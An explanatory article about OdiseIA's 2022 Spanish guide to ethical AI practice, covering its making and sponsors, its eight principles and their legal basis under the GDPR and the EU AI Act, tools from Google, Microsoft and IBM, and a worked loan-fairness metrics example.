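# OdiseIA's GuIA, a Spanish guide to good practice in ethical AI

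## What GuIA is and how it was made

*GuIA de buenas prácticas en el uso de la inteligencia artificial ética* is a 230-page Spanish guide to putting ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) into practice inside organisations. Its text dates from February 2022. OdiseIA (the Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence), a Spanish non-profit association, wrote it with the consultancy PwC Spain. Google, Microsoft, IBM and the telecoms company Telefónica supplied accounts of their own methods. The name GuIA plays on *guía*, the Spanish for "guide", and *IA*, the Spanish abbreviation for AI. OdiseIA uses the name for both the 2022 document and the wider initiative behind it.

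GuIA is meant for all the professions that now work together on AI, in any industry, according to the foreword by Juan Manuel Belloto, the OdiseIA director in charge of it. He thinks each profession now has to know something of the others' disciplines. Companies used to treat their IT department as a supplier that carried out the business side's orders, he writes. Newer technologies forced the two to work together, and digital products then brought in designers, psychologists and linguists. AI adds at least an ethicist and a lawyer. Belloto concedes that the text is quite detailed but hopes that most of it will still make sense to everyone.

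### The gap between principles and practice

Organisations that wanted ethical principles for AI already had many sets to choose from. Jessica Fjeld, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, recalled in the Center's *Q&A* (2020) that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set every other day. She noticed that some vocabulary recurred but couldn't tell how similar the documents were. Her team's review, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (January 2020), compared 36 prominent documents.

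OdiseIA made the guide because that review found a wide gap between high-level concepts and their application in the real world. OdiseIA then read 27 documents and concluded in February 2022 that nothing had changed. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the Harvard review is one of the 27 and both exercises compared published texts, which show what organisations declare but are poor evidence of how they behave.

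The people who had to apply the principles described the same difficulty, though. When the initiative began, OdiseIA co-founder Richard Benjamins said that many organisations could not tell which principles suited their sector, and that few had shared any experience of using principles in daily work (Panorama Audiovisual, 2020). David Carmona of Microsoft said at the same event that responsible AI also needed new practices throughout the development cycle and specific tools for things such as privacy and the control of algorithms.

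Throughout the guide, OdiseIA uses the word *aterrizar*, "to land", for closing the gap. Landing a principle means turning it into recommendations, a governance model (who decides what, and by which procedure) and, where possible, software that automates part of the job. Companies need this practical help because most of the harm is unintended. OdiseIA's list of well-known cases includes a hiring system that discriminated by gender and opaque algorithms that look for benefit fraud. It traces such failures to biased data, the errors that every AI system makes and models too complex for people to follow, in companies that had no controls to catch these problems during design.

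### From the launch to the text of 2022

OdiseIA was barely a year old when it announced the project. According to Fundación Pablo VI, a Spanish foundation whose director sat on OdiseIA's first board, the observatory launched on 17 September 2019 at Google Campus as an independent association of companies, universities, institutions and individuals. The board also included Idoia Salazar, a journalist and university lecturer who became OdiseIA's president, and Benjamins, who then led the responsible use of AI at Telefónica. An undated notice from Punt TIC, a Catalan government site, describes a crowdfunding campaign to set up the observatory as an independent association. By February 2022, OdiseIA had more than 200 individual members and 11 corporate ones. It is still active, and OdiseIA (2026) announced an international movement called OdiseIA4Human in October, with Salazar as spokesperson.

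GuIA began with an online event on 27 November 2020. Carme Artigas spoke for the government as head of SEDIA, the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, which Spain had created that January. She described technological, ethical, regulatory and social challenges, and argued that AI needed a framework of trust if it was to help the economy recover. Google, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica also sent speakers. Pilar Manchón of Google hoped the result would help organisations use AI responsibly without making them less able to innovate or compete. She also said that some goals, for example in precision and explainability (how far people can understand a system's decisions), were still beyond the state of the art.

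According to Panorama Audiovisual, the organisers planned to publish conclusions from the event in the first quarter of 2021. In the second quarter, experts from different sectors would analyse the material together and contribute their real needs, with workshops for companies and public organisations. A public presentation, with the government taking part, would follow in October 2021. Belloto gave a looser date, the end of 2021, and promised practical use cases and existing good practices from companies and public bodies in several sectors.

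OdiseIA instead spent six months after the launch working out the initiative's strategy and structure. It received several technical proposals, chose PwC's and started work in June 2021, when the workshops should have been nearly over. The text came out in February 2022, about four months after its promised presentation date.

The change in content matters more than the delay. The plan at the launch was for the sectors to shape the guide before publication. Instead, OdiseIA wrote a general guide first and left the sectors to a second phase, which had only just begun when it finished the text. Belloto explains the order by calling technology companies the first link in the chain, since they make many of the products that other firms use or build on. That is a fair reason to start with them, but as a result the 2022 guide draws its practical material from three technology suppliers and one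 adopter, Telefónica, with no public body among them.

It is unclear whether the promised public event took place or in what form OdiseIA first presented the finished guide. PwC Spain hosts the document on its website, and OdiseIA opened a LinkedIn channel where readers could get it.

### Who did the work and who paid for it

PwC worked without a fee. PwC, Google and Microsoft sponsored the initiative, and SEDIA supported it. OdiseIA thanks IBM and Telefónica for their collaboration but does not name them as sponsors. The four technology companies provided the accounts of tools and procedures that fill much of the book, and OdiseIA condensed them and put them into a common order.

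Belloto thanks "more than 30" contributors, but the list at the back has 25 names from PwC, 13 from OdiseIA and 13 from the four companies. Salazar, Benjamins and Belloto came up with the idea and the strategy, while Belloto and PwC's Armando Martínez Polo coordinated the work. OdiseIA says that a single ethicist, technologist and lawyer could have written the report, but that this would not have created a community around it.

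These arrangements affect how far readers can rely on the guide's contents. Two of the three companies whose technology the guide presents also helped to pay for it. PwC sells advice on AI strategy and risk, so having its name on a free national guide has some commercial value. Benjamins had led responsible AI at Telefónica, whose experience the guide presents as a success story. OdiseIA is open about the sponsorship and about PwC's unpaid work, and nothing suggests that a sponsor dictated the text. But summarising and ordering a company's account of its methods does not independently test whether those methods succeed.

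### Three aims and a three-layer framework

OdiseIA planned the guide as part of a larger initiative with three aims: research, of which the guide is the first result; teaching, through business schools and universities; and a community in which organisations that took no part in the research can consult the practices and add their own. Readers could comment through the LinkedIn channel, and OdiseIA planned to work their comments into later editions. It already had some teaching experience, having trained more than 100 public employees in AI and its ethics between April and July 2021 at SEDIA's invitation. The participants rated the course 8.8 out of 10, which measures their satisfaction but not whether they did anything differently afterwards.

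The GuIA framework organises the guide's contents into three linked layers. The first contains eight ethical principles that OdiseIA distilled from the 27 documents. The second links each principle to the relevant law. The third describes the technology and governance an organisation can use to apply the principle, from a system's strategy and conception through implementation to operation. A reader should be able to start from a principle such as privacy, find the related legal duties, and then find a tool or procedure. OdiseIA says that in many cases the guide goes as far as the necessary algorithm, but not the code itself.

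### Where ethics ends and law begins

The second layer depends on OdiseIA's distinction between ethics and law. The guide uses "ethics" to mean voluntary norms that no court enforces. Law sets out what people may, must and must not do, and the authorities can punish a breach. OdiseIA sets a higher standard for ethics than for law, since a company can act lawfully and still do something that society finds wrong.

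Its definition of ethical AI is less satisfactory. A use of AI is ethical, OdiseIA writes, when it has no negative social or ethical impact. That is partly circular, and no system could strictly meet it, given that OdiseIA itself says AI always makes some errors. The procedure that follows is more workable:

1. The organisation selects the principles that matter most in its sector. Robustness weighs heavily in industry, for instance, and explainability in health care.
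2. It estimates the harm if the system goes wrong, from the severity, the scale and the probability of an error. A bad film recommendation and a missed cancer are very different mistakes.
3. It applies "ethics by design", a method that combines principles, staff training, a questionnaire with recommendations, technical tools and a governance model for the system's whole life cycle.
4. It decides what to do about the risks it has found. If it cannot remove the ones it considers unacceptable, the ethical course is not to use AI for that purpose.

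The test is therefore whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and without a legal rule the company judges this for itself. A statute could require a rigorous process before anyone puts a high-risk system into service and penalize those who skip it, and a certificate could attest that the company had done everything possible to avoid unacceptable risks. The European Commission had proposed such a statute, the AI Act, in April 2021, and the EU institutions were still debating it when OdiseIA finished the guide. Belloto warned companies that they would have to start adjusting to it in less than two years.

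OdiseIA sees the boundary between ethics and law as moving. When an innovation does harm, the public and the press debate it, politicians respond, and some of what was voluntary becomes compulsory. As an example, OdiseIA cites the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, which drew more than 1,200 responses. Ninety per cent of respondents thought AI could infringe fundamental rights, and 42 per cent wanted new legislation. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures are better evidence of the pressure on the Commission than of public opinion.

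OdiseIA uses the term *ética-normativa* for rules that turn an ethical demand into a legal one. Its example is transparency in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to give people information that is concise, accessible and in plain language. OdiseIA cites recital 58 for this, but a recital only explains a regulation, and the binding duty is in Article 12. An organisation that hides information in obscure wording still risks a fine as well as damage to its reputation.

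Some principles are harder to turn into law than others. Privacy is comparatively easy, because the law already penalises organisations that fail to protect personal data. For robustness and security, OdiseIA saw standards and quality seals emerging, but nothing that made them compulsory. Explainability is the hardest of these, because a legislator would need a measurable scale for something partly subjective. Systems that depend on one another pose a further problem. A health-care system that its makers have carefully tested for bias can still produce biased results if it takes its data from a biased system. A rule aimed at one product would miss this, so OdiseIA favours regulating the consequences of AI over regulating the technology itself.

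### Spain's AI strategy and Digital Rights Charter

Two government documents gave GuIA its place in Spanish policy. One is the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which the guide dates to December 2020 in one chapter and to November in another. December is more likely, because on 30 November Panorama Audiovisual reported Artigas speaking of the strategy's presentation as still to come. The last of the strategy's six axes deals entirely with ethics and regulation. It proposes five actions: a national quality seal for AI, observatories to assess the social impact of algorithms, a charter of digital rights, a national model for governing AI ethics with an advisory council, and forums for dialogue and public awareness. OdiseIA presents GuIA as a small contribution to several of these. Its planned community comes closest to the forums. The guide is not a seal or certificate, and following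 it gives a company no official status.

The Digital Rights Charter followed in July 2021. Its section on AI calls for systems that put people and their dignity first, and for non-discrimination, transparency, explainability, traceability and human oversight throughout the life cycle. These aims largely overlap with the guide's principles. The charter also states that people may request human intervention and challenge automated decisions that affect them personally or financially.

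However, the charter belongs with ethics under OdiseIA's own distinction, because it uses the language of rights but lacks the force of law. If an automated system had refused someone in Spain a loan in 2022, they could have quoted the charter to the bank, but they would have needed the GDPR to make the bank respond.

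## The document review and legal analysis behind the eight principles

The guide's eight principles come from a review that OdiseIA carried out in July 2021. OdiseIA identified about 150 AI ethics initiatives worldwide and studied 27 in detail. It chose those it found most notable and distinctive, looking for a variety of approaches and authors, and acknowledges that it may have left out some relevant documents. The guide includes only a seven-page summary of the full analysis, which is a long separate text.

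### Which documents OdiseIA read

OdiseIA groups seven of the 27 documents under governments, five under independent associations, four under companies and 11 under academics and independent professionals. The government group includes texts from the OECD, the G20, Germany, Australia and New Zealand, and a draft from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The association group includes texts from the trade union federation UNI Global Union and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

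The academic group includes the European Commission's ethics guidelines, a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator and a World Economic Forum guide, though most readers would not call any of these academic. It also includes the Harvard review, which is a digest of other documents, and several texts about tools and methods rather than principles. The 27 documents therefore do not provide 27 independent views on what matters in AI ethics.

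Three of the four company documents come from the guide's sponsors, Google, Microsoft and PwC, and the fourth comes from Connected Health, a health technology group. OdiseIA also analysed IBM's approach but left it out of the summary so that technology firms would not outweigh other companies. The four documents are a poor sample of what companies in general think, because they are so few and mostly come from sponsors.

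### The eight principles

The table briefly states each principle and names the groups for which the summary lists that principle, or a similar one, as a heading.

| Principle | What OdiseIA asks for | Groups with a similar heading |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | People control their personal data, and organisations use accurate, relevant data throughout the life cycle | Governments, companies |
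| Safety, security, robustness and accuracy | The system avoids unacceptable harm, resists attack and gives correct, repeatable results | Governments, associations, companies |
| Responsibility and accountability | An identifiable person or organisation answers for the system and can trace its failures | All four |
| Transparency and explainability | People know when AI decides about them, and an expert can explain how | Governments, associations |
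| Justice | The system does not discriminate, and its benefits reach everyone | All four |
| Human oversight | People can supervise the system, interrupt it and overrule it | None |
| Human values and rights | AI serves human well-being and respects dignity and fundamental rights | Governments, associations, academics |
| Environmental sustainability | AI saves energy, deals with its discarded hardware and, where possible, helps the environment | Governments, academics |

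The safety principle covers several problems that need different remedies. A system can malfunction and hurt people, an attacker can corrupt its training data ("data poisoning"), or it can be wrong too often. OdiseIA notes that the security controls specific to AI were still new and lacked standards.

Transparency is more demanding than the short definition suggests. OdiseIA accepts that not everyone will be able to follow a system's decisions, but says a human expert must be able to understand what the system does, will do or could do. Taken literally, this would rule out many systems built on neural networks, which OdiseIA describes as the hardest to explain.

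### Are these the eight most used?

OdiseIA calls its eight principles the most used among the 27 initiatives. The published summary doesn't show this, because it doesn't give the number of documents that include each principle. The headings are only a rough substitute for these counts, since each covers a group of documents.

They support the claim well for accountability and justice. Their support is weaker for environmental sustainability, which has a heading in two groups, and both headings cover sustainable development in general. Governance also has a heading in two groups but is not one of the eight principles. Human oversight has no heading of its own, though it comes up under others. The companies' entry on accountability, for example, includes a call for people to keep meaningful control. OdiseIA must have used some judgement in choosing the final list, but it doesn't explain how.

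The Harvard review did publish counts, finding fairness and non-discrimination in all 36 of its documents and human control of technology in 69 per cent. Seven of its eight themes closely match OdiseIA's principles. The remaining theme, professional responsibility, appeared in 78 per cent of the documents, but OdiseIA has environmental sustainability in its place. That choice may well be sensible for a guide written in 2022, but "most used" is the wrong description of it.

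### How the guide ties each principle to law

For each principle, OdiseIA gives a definition, an account of the relevant law and some conclusions. A closing list sorts the legal texts into binding rules and recommendations. The recommendations include the AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time, European Parliament resolutions and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

The GDPR appears among the binding rules for all eight principles because, OdiseIA explains, data protection law was filling much of the gap left by the lack of a law specific to AI. It already required organisations to assess risks in advance, build safeguards into the design and be able to prove they had complied. But the GDPR only applies when a system processes personal data. A model that controls a chemical plant may need robustness and accountability just as much, but little of data protection law would apply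 to it.

The legal support is strongest for privacy and justice. For justice, the list contains several EU directives on equal treatment, and OdiseIA explains why they are hard to enforce against an algorithm. A developer can leave out sex or race and still use data that stands in for them, such as a person's address or shopping habits. The victim rarely has evidence of the discrimination and, under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, is unlikely to get access to the source code. To get around this, OdiseIA suggests running different profiles through the system and comparing the results.

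There is hardly any binding law for the environment. OdiseIA lists the Aarhus Convention, which covers public information and participation in environmental matters, and Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets non-profit bodies represent people in data protection cases. Neither limits how much energy an AI system may use.

The legal analysis also contains two mistakes. OdiseIA places Articles 2, 3 and 9, on the EU's values and the equality of its citizens, in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They belong to the Treaty on European Union, as OdiseIA correctly says of Article 2 nine pages later. More seriously, OdiseIA writes that under product liability law a manufacturer only has to pay if someone can show fault or negligence. But the 1985 directive it cites introduced liability without fault. The injured person has to prove only the damage, the defect and the link between them,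 though even that is difficult with a complex AI system.

### Human oversight from principle to rule

Human oversight shows best how the legal layer works, because OdiseIA splits it into demands that correspond to particular rules:

- **A human presence in the decision.** Someone must be able to supervise the system, interpret its results and evaluate them, before or after they take effect. These people need training and enough authority to decide, and the organisation must be able to identify them.
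- **Awareness.** People must know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
- **Control for those affected.** AI should not manipulate people or unjustifiably direct them. They may choose to rely on it for efficiency, but this does not remove anyone's responsibility.

A bank might use a model to assess loan applications. If an employee evaluates each result before the bank decides, the decision is only partly automated. If the model refuses the loan automatically, any review comes afterwards.

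Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions, such as a fully automated refusal of credit, that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the customer explicitly consents. Where the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the customer has the right to human intervention, to give their own point of view and to contest the result. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank therefore cannot count on avoiding Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

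Article 22 helps the customer after the event, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act starts with the design of the system. The final wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, keeps the structure that OdiseIA described in 2022. The provider of a high-risk system must build in oversight measures, identify measures for the organisation that will use it, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

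The EU softened some of these requirements before adoption. The 2021 proposal called for overseers to "fully understand" the system, while the adopted article calls for them to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations, and applies the whole list only "as appropriate and proportionate". But the stop procedure must now bring the system to a halt in a safe state, which matters for systems such as vehicles and industrial robots, where an abrupt stop can be dangerous.

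Remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face, is subject to a stricter rule. OdiseIA reported in 2022 that at least two people would have to verify a match before anyone acted on it. In the final version, they must do so separately and have the necessary competence, training and authority. But the European Commission's text contains an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can drop the second check as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their freedom. Recital 73 of the AI Act adds that both people may belong to the same organisation, that one of them may be the system's operator, and that automatic logs can be a sufficient record of the two checks. The second check may add little protection if both people trust the system.

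OdiseIA recognises this weakness in general terms, warning that oversight cannot be effective if the people responsible don't really understand the system and its effects. But its chapter on justice advises people to follow a system that has proved fair and inclusive, and not to apply human criteria that could lead to injustice. That may be good advice when the evidence is strong, but it encourages the deference that Article 14 is meant to prevent. OdiseIA doesn't say how an overseer should tell a justified objection from a prejudice.

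Regulators will have trouble with this too. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it remains hard to set clear standards for whether oversight is effective, whether overseers recognise automation bias and whether they understand a system's limits well enough. For example, it is much easier for an inspector to check that a stop button exists than to check that a tired employee would press it.

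### The warning about ethics washing

In its chapter on human values and rights, OdiseIA warns that companies sometimes use general references to ethics to whitewash their AI systems. It considers the danger greatest with broad principles like this one, since a company can promise to respect human values without committing to anything specific. OdiseIA responds that human rights create specific obligations that neither public authorities nor private organisations can avoid, and it calls for risk analyses, audits, and indicators that measure compliance.

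This warning is fair, and it applies to the guide. For most principles, the legal list cites at least some specific articles or specialised laws, but for human values and rights it cites only whole texts: the Treaty on European Union, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights and the GDPR. The Charter and the Convention also address mainly states and EU institutions, and apply to companies largely through ordinary legislation. The chapter proposes indicators but doesn't supply any, so a company could quote all of it without changing its practices.

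### What has changed since February 2022

The biggest change is that the AI Act has moved from the recommendations to the binding rules. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, the year OdiseIA gave in its chart of the coming legal framework. The adopted law also partly meets two of OdiseIA's criticisms of the proposal, that it was vague on explainability and gave no specific guarantees to the people affected. Article 86 now gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, and Article 85 lets them complain to the supervising authority.

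Most high-risk duties, including those in Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028, the last main milestone on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The period Belloto gave as "less than two years" is now almost six for the part of the law that matters most to the guide's readers.

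Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. If a provider has put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, the European Union lets it keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit some duties, including human oversight, for AI in products whose own safety rules give equivalent protection.

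Because of the delay, the duties in OdiseIA's account of human oversight start at different times. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2026, under what is now Article 50 (Article 52 in the proposal). The design duties of Article 14 will not apply for at least another year. Until then, the applicant in the loan example has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR.

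Another part of the 2026 amendment affects the justice principle. To find out whether a system discriminates by ethnicity or health, a company may need the sensitive data that the GDPR restricts. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems and models, where strictly necessary. The company must show that other data would not be enough, protect the sensitive data and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

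The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity replaced the 2016 directive on OdiseIA's list in October 2024. It covers more sectors, so a company that used the guide to decide whether the rules applied to it could now get the wrong answer. It also makes company management responsible for approving and overseeing security measures. For significant incidents, it sets deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification.

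Liability law is about to change as well. A new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These changes address much of OdiseIA's complaint that the 1985 directive's concepts were out of date.

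The new directive, however, compensates for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. Job applicants rejected by a biased system have usually suffered none of these. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. These applicants still depend on national liability law, equality law and the GDPR.

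Readers can no longer rely on these entries in OdiseIA's legal list as they stand:

| Entry in the 2022 list | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act proposal, as a recommendation | Binding law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, with amendments and staggered dates |
| Directive 2016/1148 on network security | NIS2, Directive 2022/2555, has replaced it |
| Directive 85/374 on defective products | Directive 2024/2853 takes over for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
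| Parliament's 2017 and 2020 resolutions on liability | Never binding, and the Commission has dropped its own later proposal on AI liability |
| Directive 2010/18 on parental leave | Directive 2019/1158 replaced it in August 2022 |
| Regulation 2021/1232 on online child sexual abuse | A temporary measure, which a first extension carried to 3 April 2026; check for any renewal |
| Articles 2, 3 and 9 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | Wrong treaty from the start; they belong to the Treaty on European Union |

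The GDPR, the Charter and the main equality directives remain sound starting points. The chapters behind the list need to be read with the same care, because they also cite older laws on machinery and general product safety for which the EU has since adopted replacements.

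## What Google, Microsoft and IBM contributed

The material on technology and governance in the guide's third layer comes almost entirely from companies. OdiseIA and PwC held working sessions with teams from Google, Microsoft and IBM, then added sources the teams had suggested and other material the companies had published. The accounts of the three companies fill about 140 pages, more than half the guide.

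Each account covers the company's general approach, its recommended practices, the principles it concentrates on and its tools. OdiseIA and PwC describe the accounts as summaries "sin interpretaciones" (without interpretation). The summaries therefore stay close to what the companies said, but OdiseIA and PwC don't compare the companies, question them or point out where they disagree. One passage, which summarises an article by Tracy Pizzo Frey of Google, still uses "we" to mean Google.

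### Google's two reviews

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, listing its objectives and the uses it would not pursue. In its practical work, it concentrates on fairness, interpretability (its word for explainability), privacy and security. It uses "security" to mean that a system behaves as intended even when someone attacks it.

Google Cloud ran two separate reviews. The product review assessed a product's risks and opportunities under each principle and led to a plan for bringing it into line with the principles. The deal review examined custom AI for a particular customer, well before anyone signed a contract. Because the reviewers had already examined the general products, they could focus on what was unusual about the customer's use. The committees included junior staff and senior executives, and several members had backgrounds in social science, philosophy or ethics. Over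 time, their decisions formed a kind of case law.

Google's best-known advice here is that there is no ethics checklist. Two projects may use the same technology but differ in their data, purpose or setting, so a decision tree that sorts uses into good and bad will sometimes be wrong. Frey adds that the principles rarely give a direct answer about how to build a product. The advice is reasonable for a company with expert committees, but a small firm without one may find it hard to use. Google says it does not disclose every decision, and it gives no figures for how often a review stopped a product or a deal.

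Google divides the life cycle into five stages and lists tools for each. Many of them work with TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library:

- **TensorFlow Data Validation**, for preparing data, calculates statistics for each variable. It can reveal missing values, groups with very few examples, and differences between the training data and the data the system meets in use.
- **MinDiff**, for training, penalises a model when the scores it gives to two groups have different distributions. Google reports consistent success with models that choose between two answers and calls other uses experimental.
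- **Model Cards**, for deployment, are short documents that tell users about a model's data, performance and weaknesses.

On security, Google said that the best defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) were not yet reliable enough for real products. In most cases, it advised against building systems where such an attack could do serious harm.

The account also includes Google's views on regulation, which fit less well in a guide to good practice. Google says that self-regulation and co-regulation have been very successful in curbing careless uses of AI, and that they will remain the most effective approach in the great majority of cases. It wants changes to general liability law only after thorough research has shown that existing laws fail. Google had a stake in these questions, which the EU institutions were then debating. OdiseIA itself saw a role for a law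 penalising companies that skipped a rigorous process, but it does not discuss how its view differs from Google's.

### Microsoft's route for sensitive cases

Microsoft has six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Within the company, the Aether committee gives expert advice, the Office of Responsible AI sets the rules and reviews sensitive cases, and a team called RAISE helps engineers adopt the necessary tools and processes.

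If a partner company proposes a project that may be a sensitive use, a "Responsible AI Champ" looks at it first and passes it to the Office. The Office collects more information through an impact assessment and may consult specialists or a panel. It then issues written guidance, which normally applies only to that use and does not replace legal or security checks. Microsoft's examples of sensitive uses include systems that could deny people health care or a job, cause physical or emotional harm, or infringe human rights. Another organisation could copy this procedure fairly easily if it has someone with the authority to reject a project.

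Microsoft's life cycle has three phases: evaluation, development and deployment. Teams first assess the likely impact, then test a nearly finished version with real data and users, and plan in advance how to withdraw the system. Before release, they also try to make the system fair without reducing its accuracy and performance too much. Microsoft does not say how large a reduction is acceptable, although this may be the hardest decision in the process.

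Three of its tools belong mainly to development and testing:

- **Fairlearn** compares a model's errors and selection rates between groups and offers algorithms to reduce the differences. Microsoft warns that it cannot carry out a fairness assessment by itself.
- **Error Analysis** searches for the kinds of cases in which a model fails most often. In Microsoft's illustration, a model is wrong on 24 per cent of 16,281 records. Among husbands and wives with capital gains of no more than 7,055.50, it is wrong on 41 per cent, and this group accounts for 72 per cent of all the errors.
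- **Counterfit** automates attacks on AI systems so that a company can find weaknesses before someone else does. Microsoft surveyed 28 organisations about protecting AI systems, and 25 said they lacked the right tools.

Microsoft also offers an AI Fairness Checklist, developed through research with 48 practitioners. It conflicts with Google's advice less than it appears to, because Google objects to lists that deliver a verdict, whereas Microsoft wants teams to add, change and remove items to suit each project. OdiseIA does not explain this distinction.

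### IBM's toolkits

IBM focuses on explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. It has had an AI ethics board since 2018. Each business unit has a "focal point", a person who helps assess the unit's products and takes difficult questions to the board. Employees must take ethics training.

IBM's account gives more technical detail than the other two. The company's AI Fairness 360 toolkit has 75 metrics for detecting bias and 13 algorithms for reducing it. Four of the algorithms change the training data, six change how the model learns and three change the model's decisions afterwards. IBM recommends reducing bias at the earliest stage the team can control.

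Another toolkit, AI Explainability 360, offers different explanations for different people. If a bank uses a model to decide on loans, its data scientist needs to understand the model's general behaviour, while a rejected applicant needs to know what would have changed the result. IBM advises using directly interpretable models, such as decision trees, for systems subject to regulation. For "black box" models, where people can see only the inputs and outputs, an additional model or algorithm has to produce the explanation.

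Both toolkits are free and open source. They are also the basis of Watson OpenScale, a paid IBM product that monitors models already in operation and has a visual interface for people without technical training. There is nothing improper about this, but putting the principles into daily practice can lead to buying an IBM product, and OdiseIA and PwC do not compare it with its competitors.

### Which of the eight principles have tools

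The companies' lists do not match OdiseIA's eight principles, and OdiseIA left each list unchanged. The following table is therefore an interpretation of the three companies' accounts and does not come from the guide.

| GuIA principle | Google | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | Tools | Tools | Tools |
| Safety, security, robustness and accuracy | Tools | Tools | Tools |
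| Responsibility and accountability | Internal reviews | Principle and internal reviews | Ethics board |
| Transparency and explainability | Tools | Tools | Tools |
| Justice | Tools | Tools | Tools |
| Human oversight | Some design advice | Guidelines | General aim |
| Human values and rights | Commitments and outside assessments | Part of case reviews | General aim |
| Environmental sustainability | No principle or tool | Brief mention | No principle or tool |

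Only four of the eight principles have dedicated software from all three companies, and Google concentrates on the same four. Engineers can also turn these four into measurements most easily. Accountability depends mostly on who has the authority to decide, and Microsoft says it is closer to a practice than to something a tool can implement.

The gap matters more for human oversight, which has some of the most detailed legal requirements in the guide's second layer. Microsoft offers the most on this subject. Its 18 guidelines on human-AI interaction advise designers to make clear how well a system works and to make the system easy to dismiss or correct. They would help someone who wants to overrule a system, but they do not measure whether people do so when it is wrong.

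The companies offer mainly commitments and internal reviews on human values and rights, an area where OdiseIA warns about ethics washing. They offer even less on the environment, where Microsoft says in one paragraph, with a few references, that it is introducing sustainable engineering into AI development.

### Fairness as a worked example

Fairness is the easiest principle to trace from idea to measurement. Google recommends comparing false-positive and false-negative rates between groups. If a bank's model approves or refuses loans, and "positive" means approval, a false positive is an approved applicant who fails to repay, and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid. The numbers below are invented, with 100 applicants in each group.

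| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 45 | 35 |
| Would repay, refused (false negative) | 5 | 15 |
| Would not repay, refused | 35 | 45 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positive) | 15 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False-negative rate | 5 of 50, or 10% | 15 of 50, or 30% |
| False-positive rate | 15 of 50, or 30% | 5 of 50, or 10% |

A reliable applicant in group B is three times as likely to be refused as one in group A. A check of overall accuracy would miss this because the model is right about 80 people in each group. Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so group B's extra refusals cancel out group A's extra bad loans.

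Three of IBM's metrics would reveal a difference:

- **Statistical parity difference** compares approval rates. The model approves 40 per cent of group B and 60 per cent of group A, a difference of minus 20 percentage points.
- **Disparate impact** divides one approval rate by the other: 40 divided by 60, or about 0.67. A value of 1 would mean equal rates.
- **Equal opportunity difference** looks only at people who would repay. The model approves 70 per cent of them in group B and 90 per cent in group A, which is again minus 20 points.

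These metrics will not always agree, and Microsoft notes that many fairness metrics can't be satisfied at the same time. IBM links the choice between them to two views of the world, and the bank can't determine mathematically which is right. If it believes the groups are equally able to repay and its data reflect past disadvantage, it should compare approval rates. If it believes the data describe each person's ability accurately, it should compare error rates.

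IBM also supplies a decision tree, from the University of Chicago's Aequitas project, for choosing a first metric. Users answer whether a decision could harm people or is meant to help them, and whether it affects a very small share of the population. The Spanish explanation misstates the second question as whether the data include a small share of the population. A bank could have data on everyone in a city and refuse only a few, so the mistake could lead it to the wrong metric. Teams also need to check what their software counts as positive. If "positive" means refusal, the reliable applicants the bank turned away are false positives.

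Once the bank has found the gap, it can give some training examples more weight, change how the model learns or adjust the final decisions. Fairlearn can adjust the decisions without retraining the model. Suppose the bank makes approval easier for group B, and the model then approves 45 of the group's reliable applicants and 15 of the others. The error rates now match those of group A, and accuracy is still 80 per cent. But ten more people in group B have loans they will not repay, which may leave them worse off. The method also uses group membership to decide who gets a loan, so the bank would need to check whether that is itself unlawful discrimination.

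A bank doesn't normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate the false negatives, and the estimate may carry over the bias the bank is looking for.

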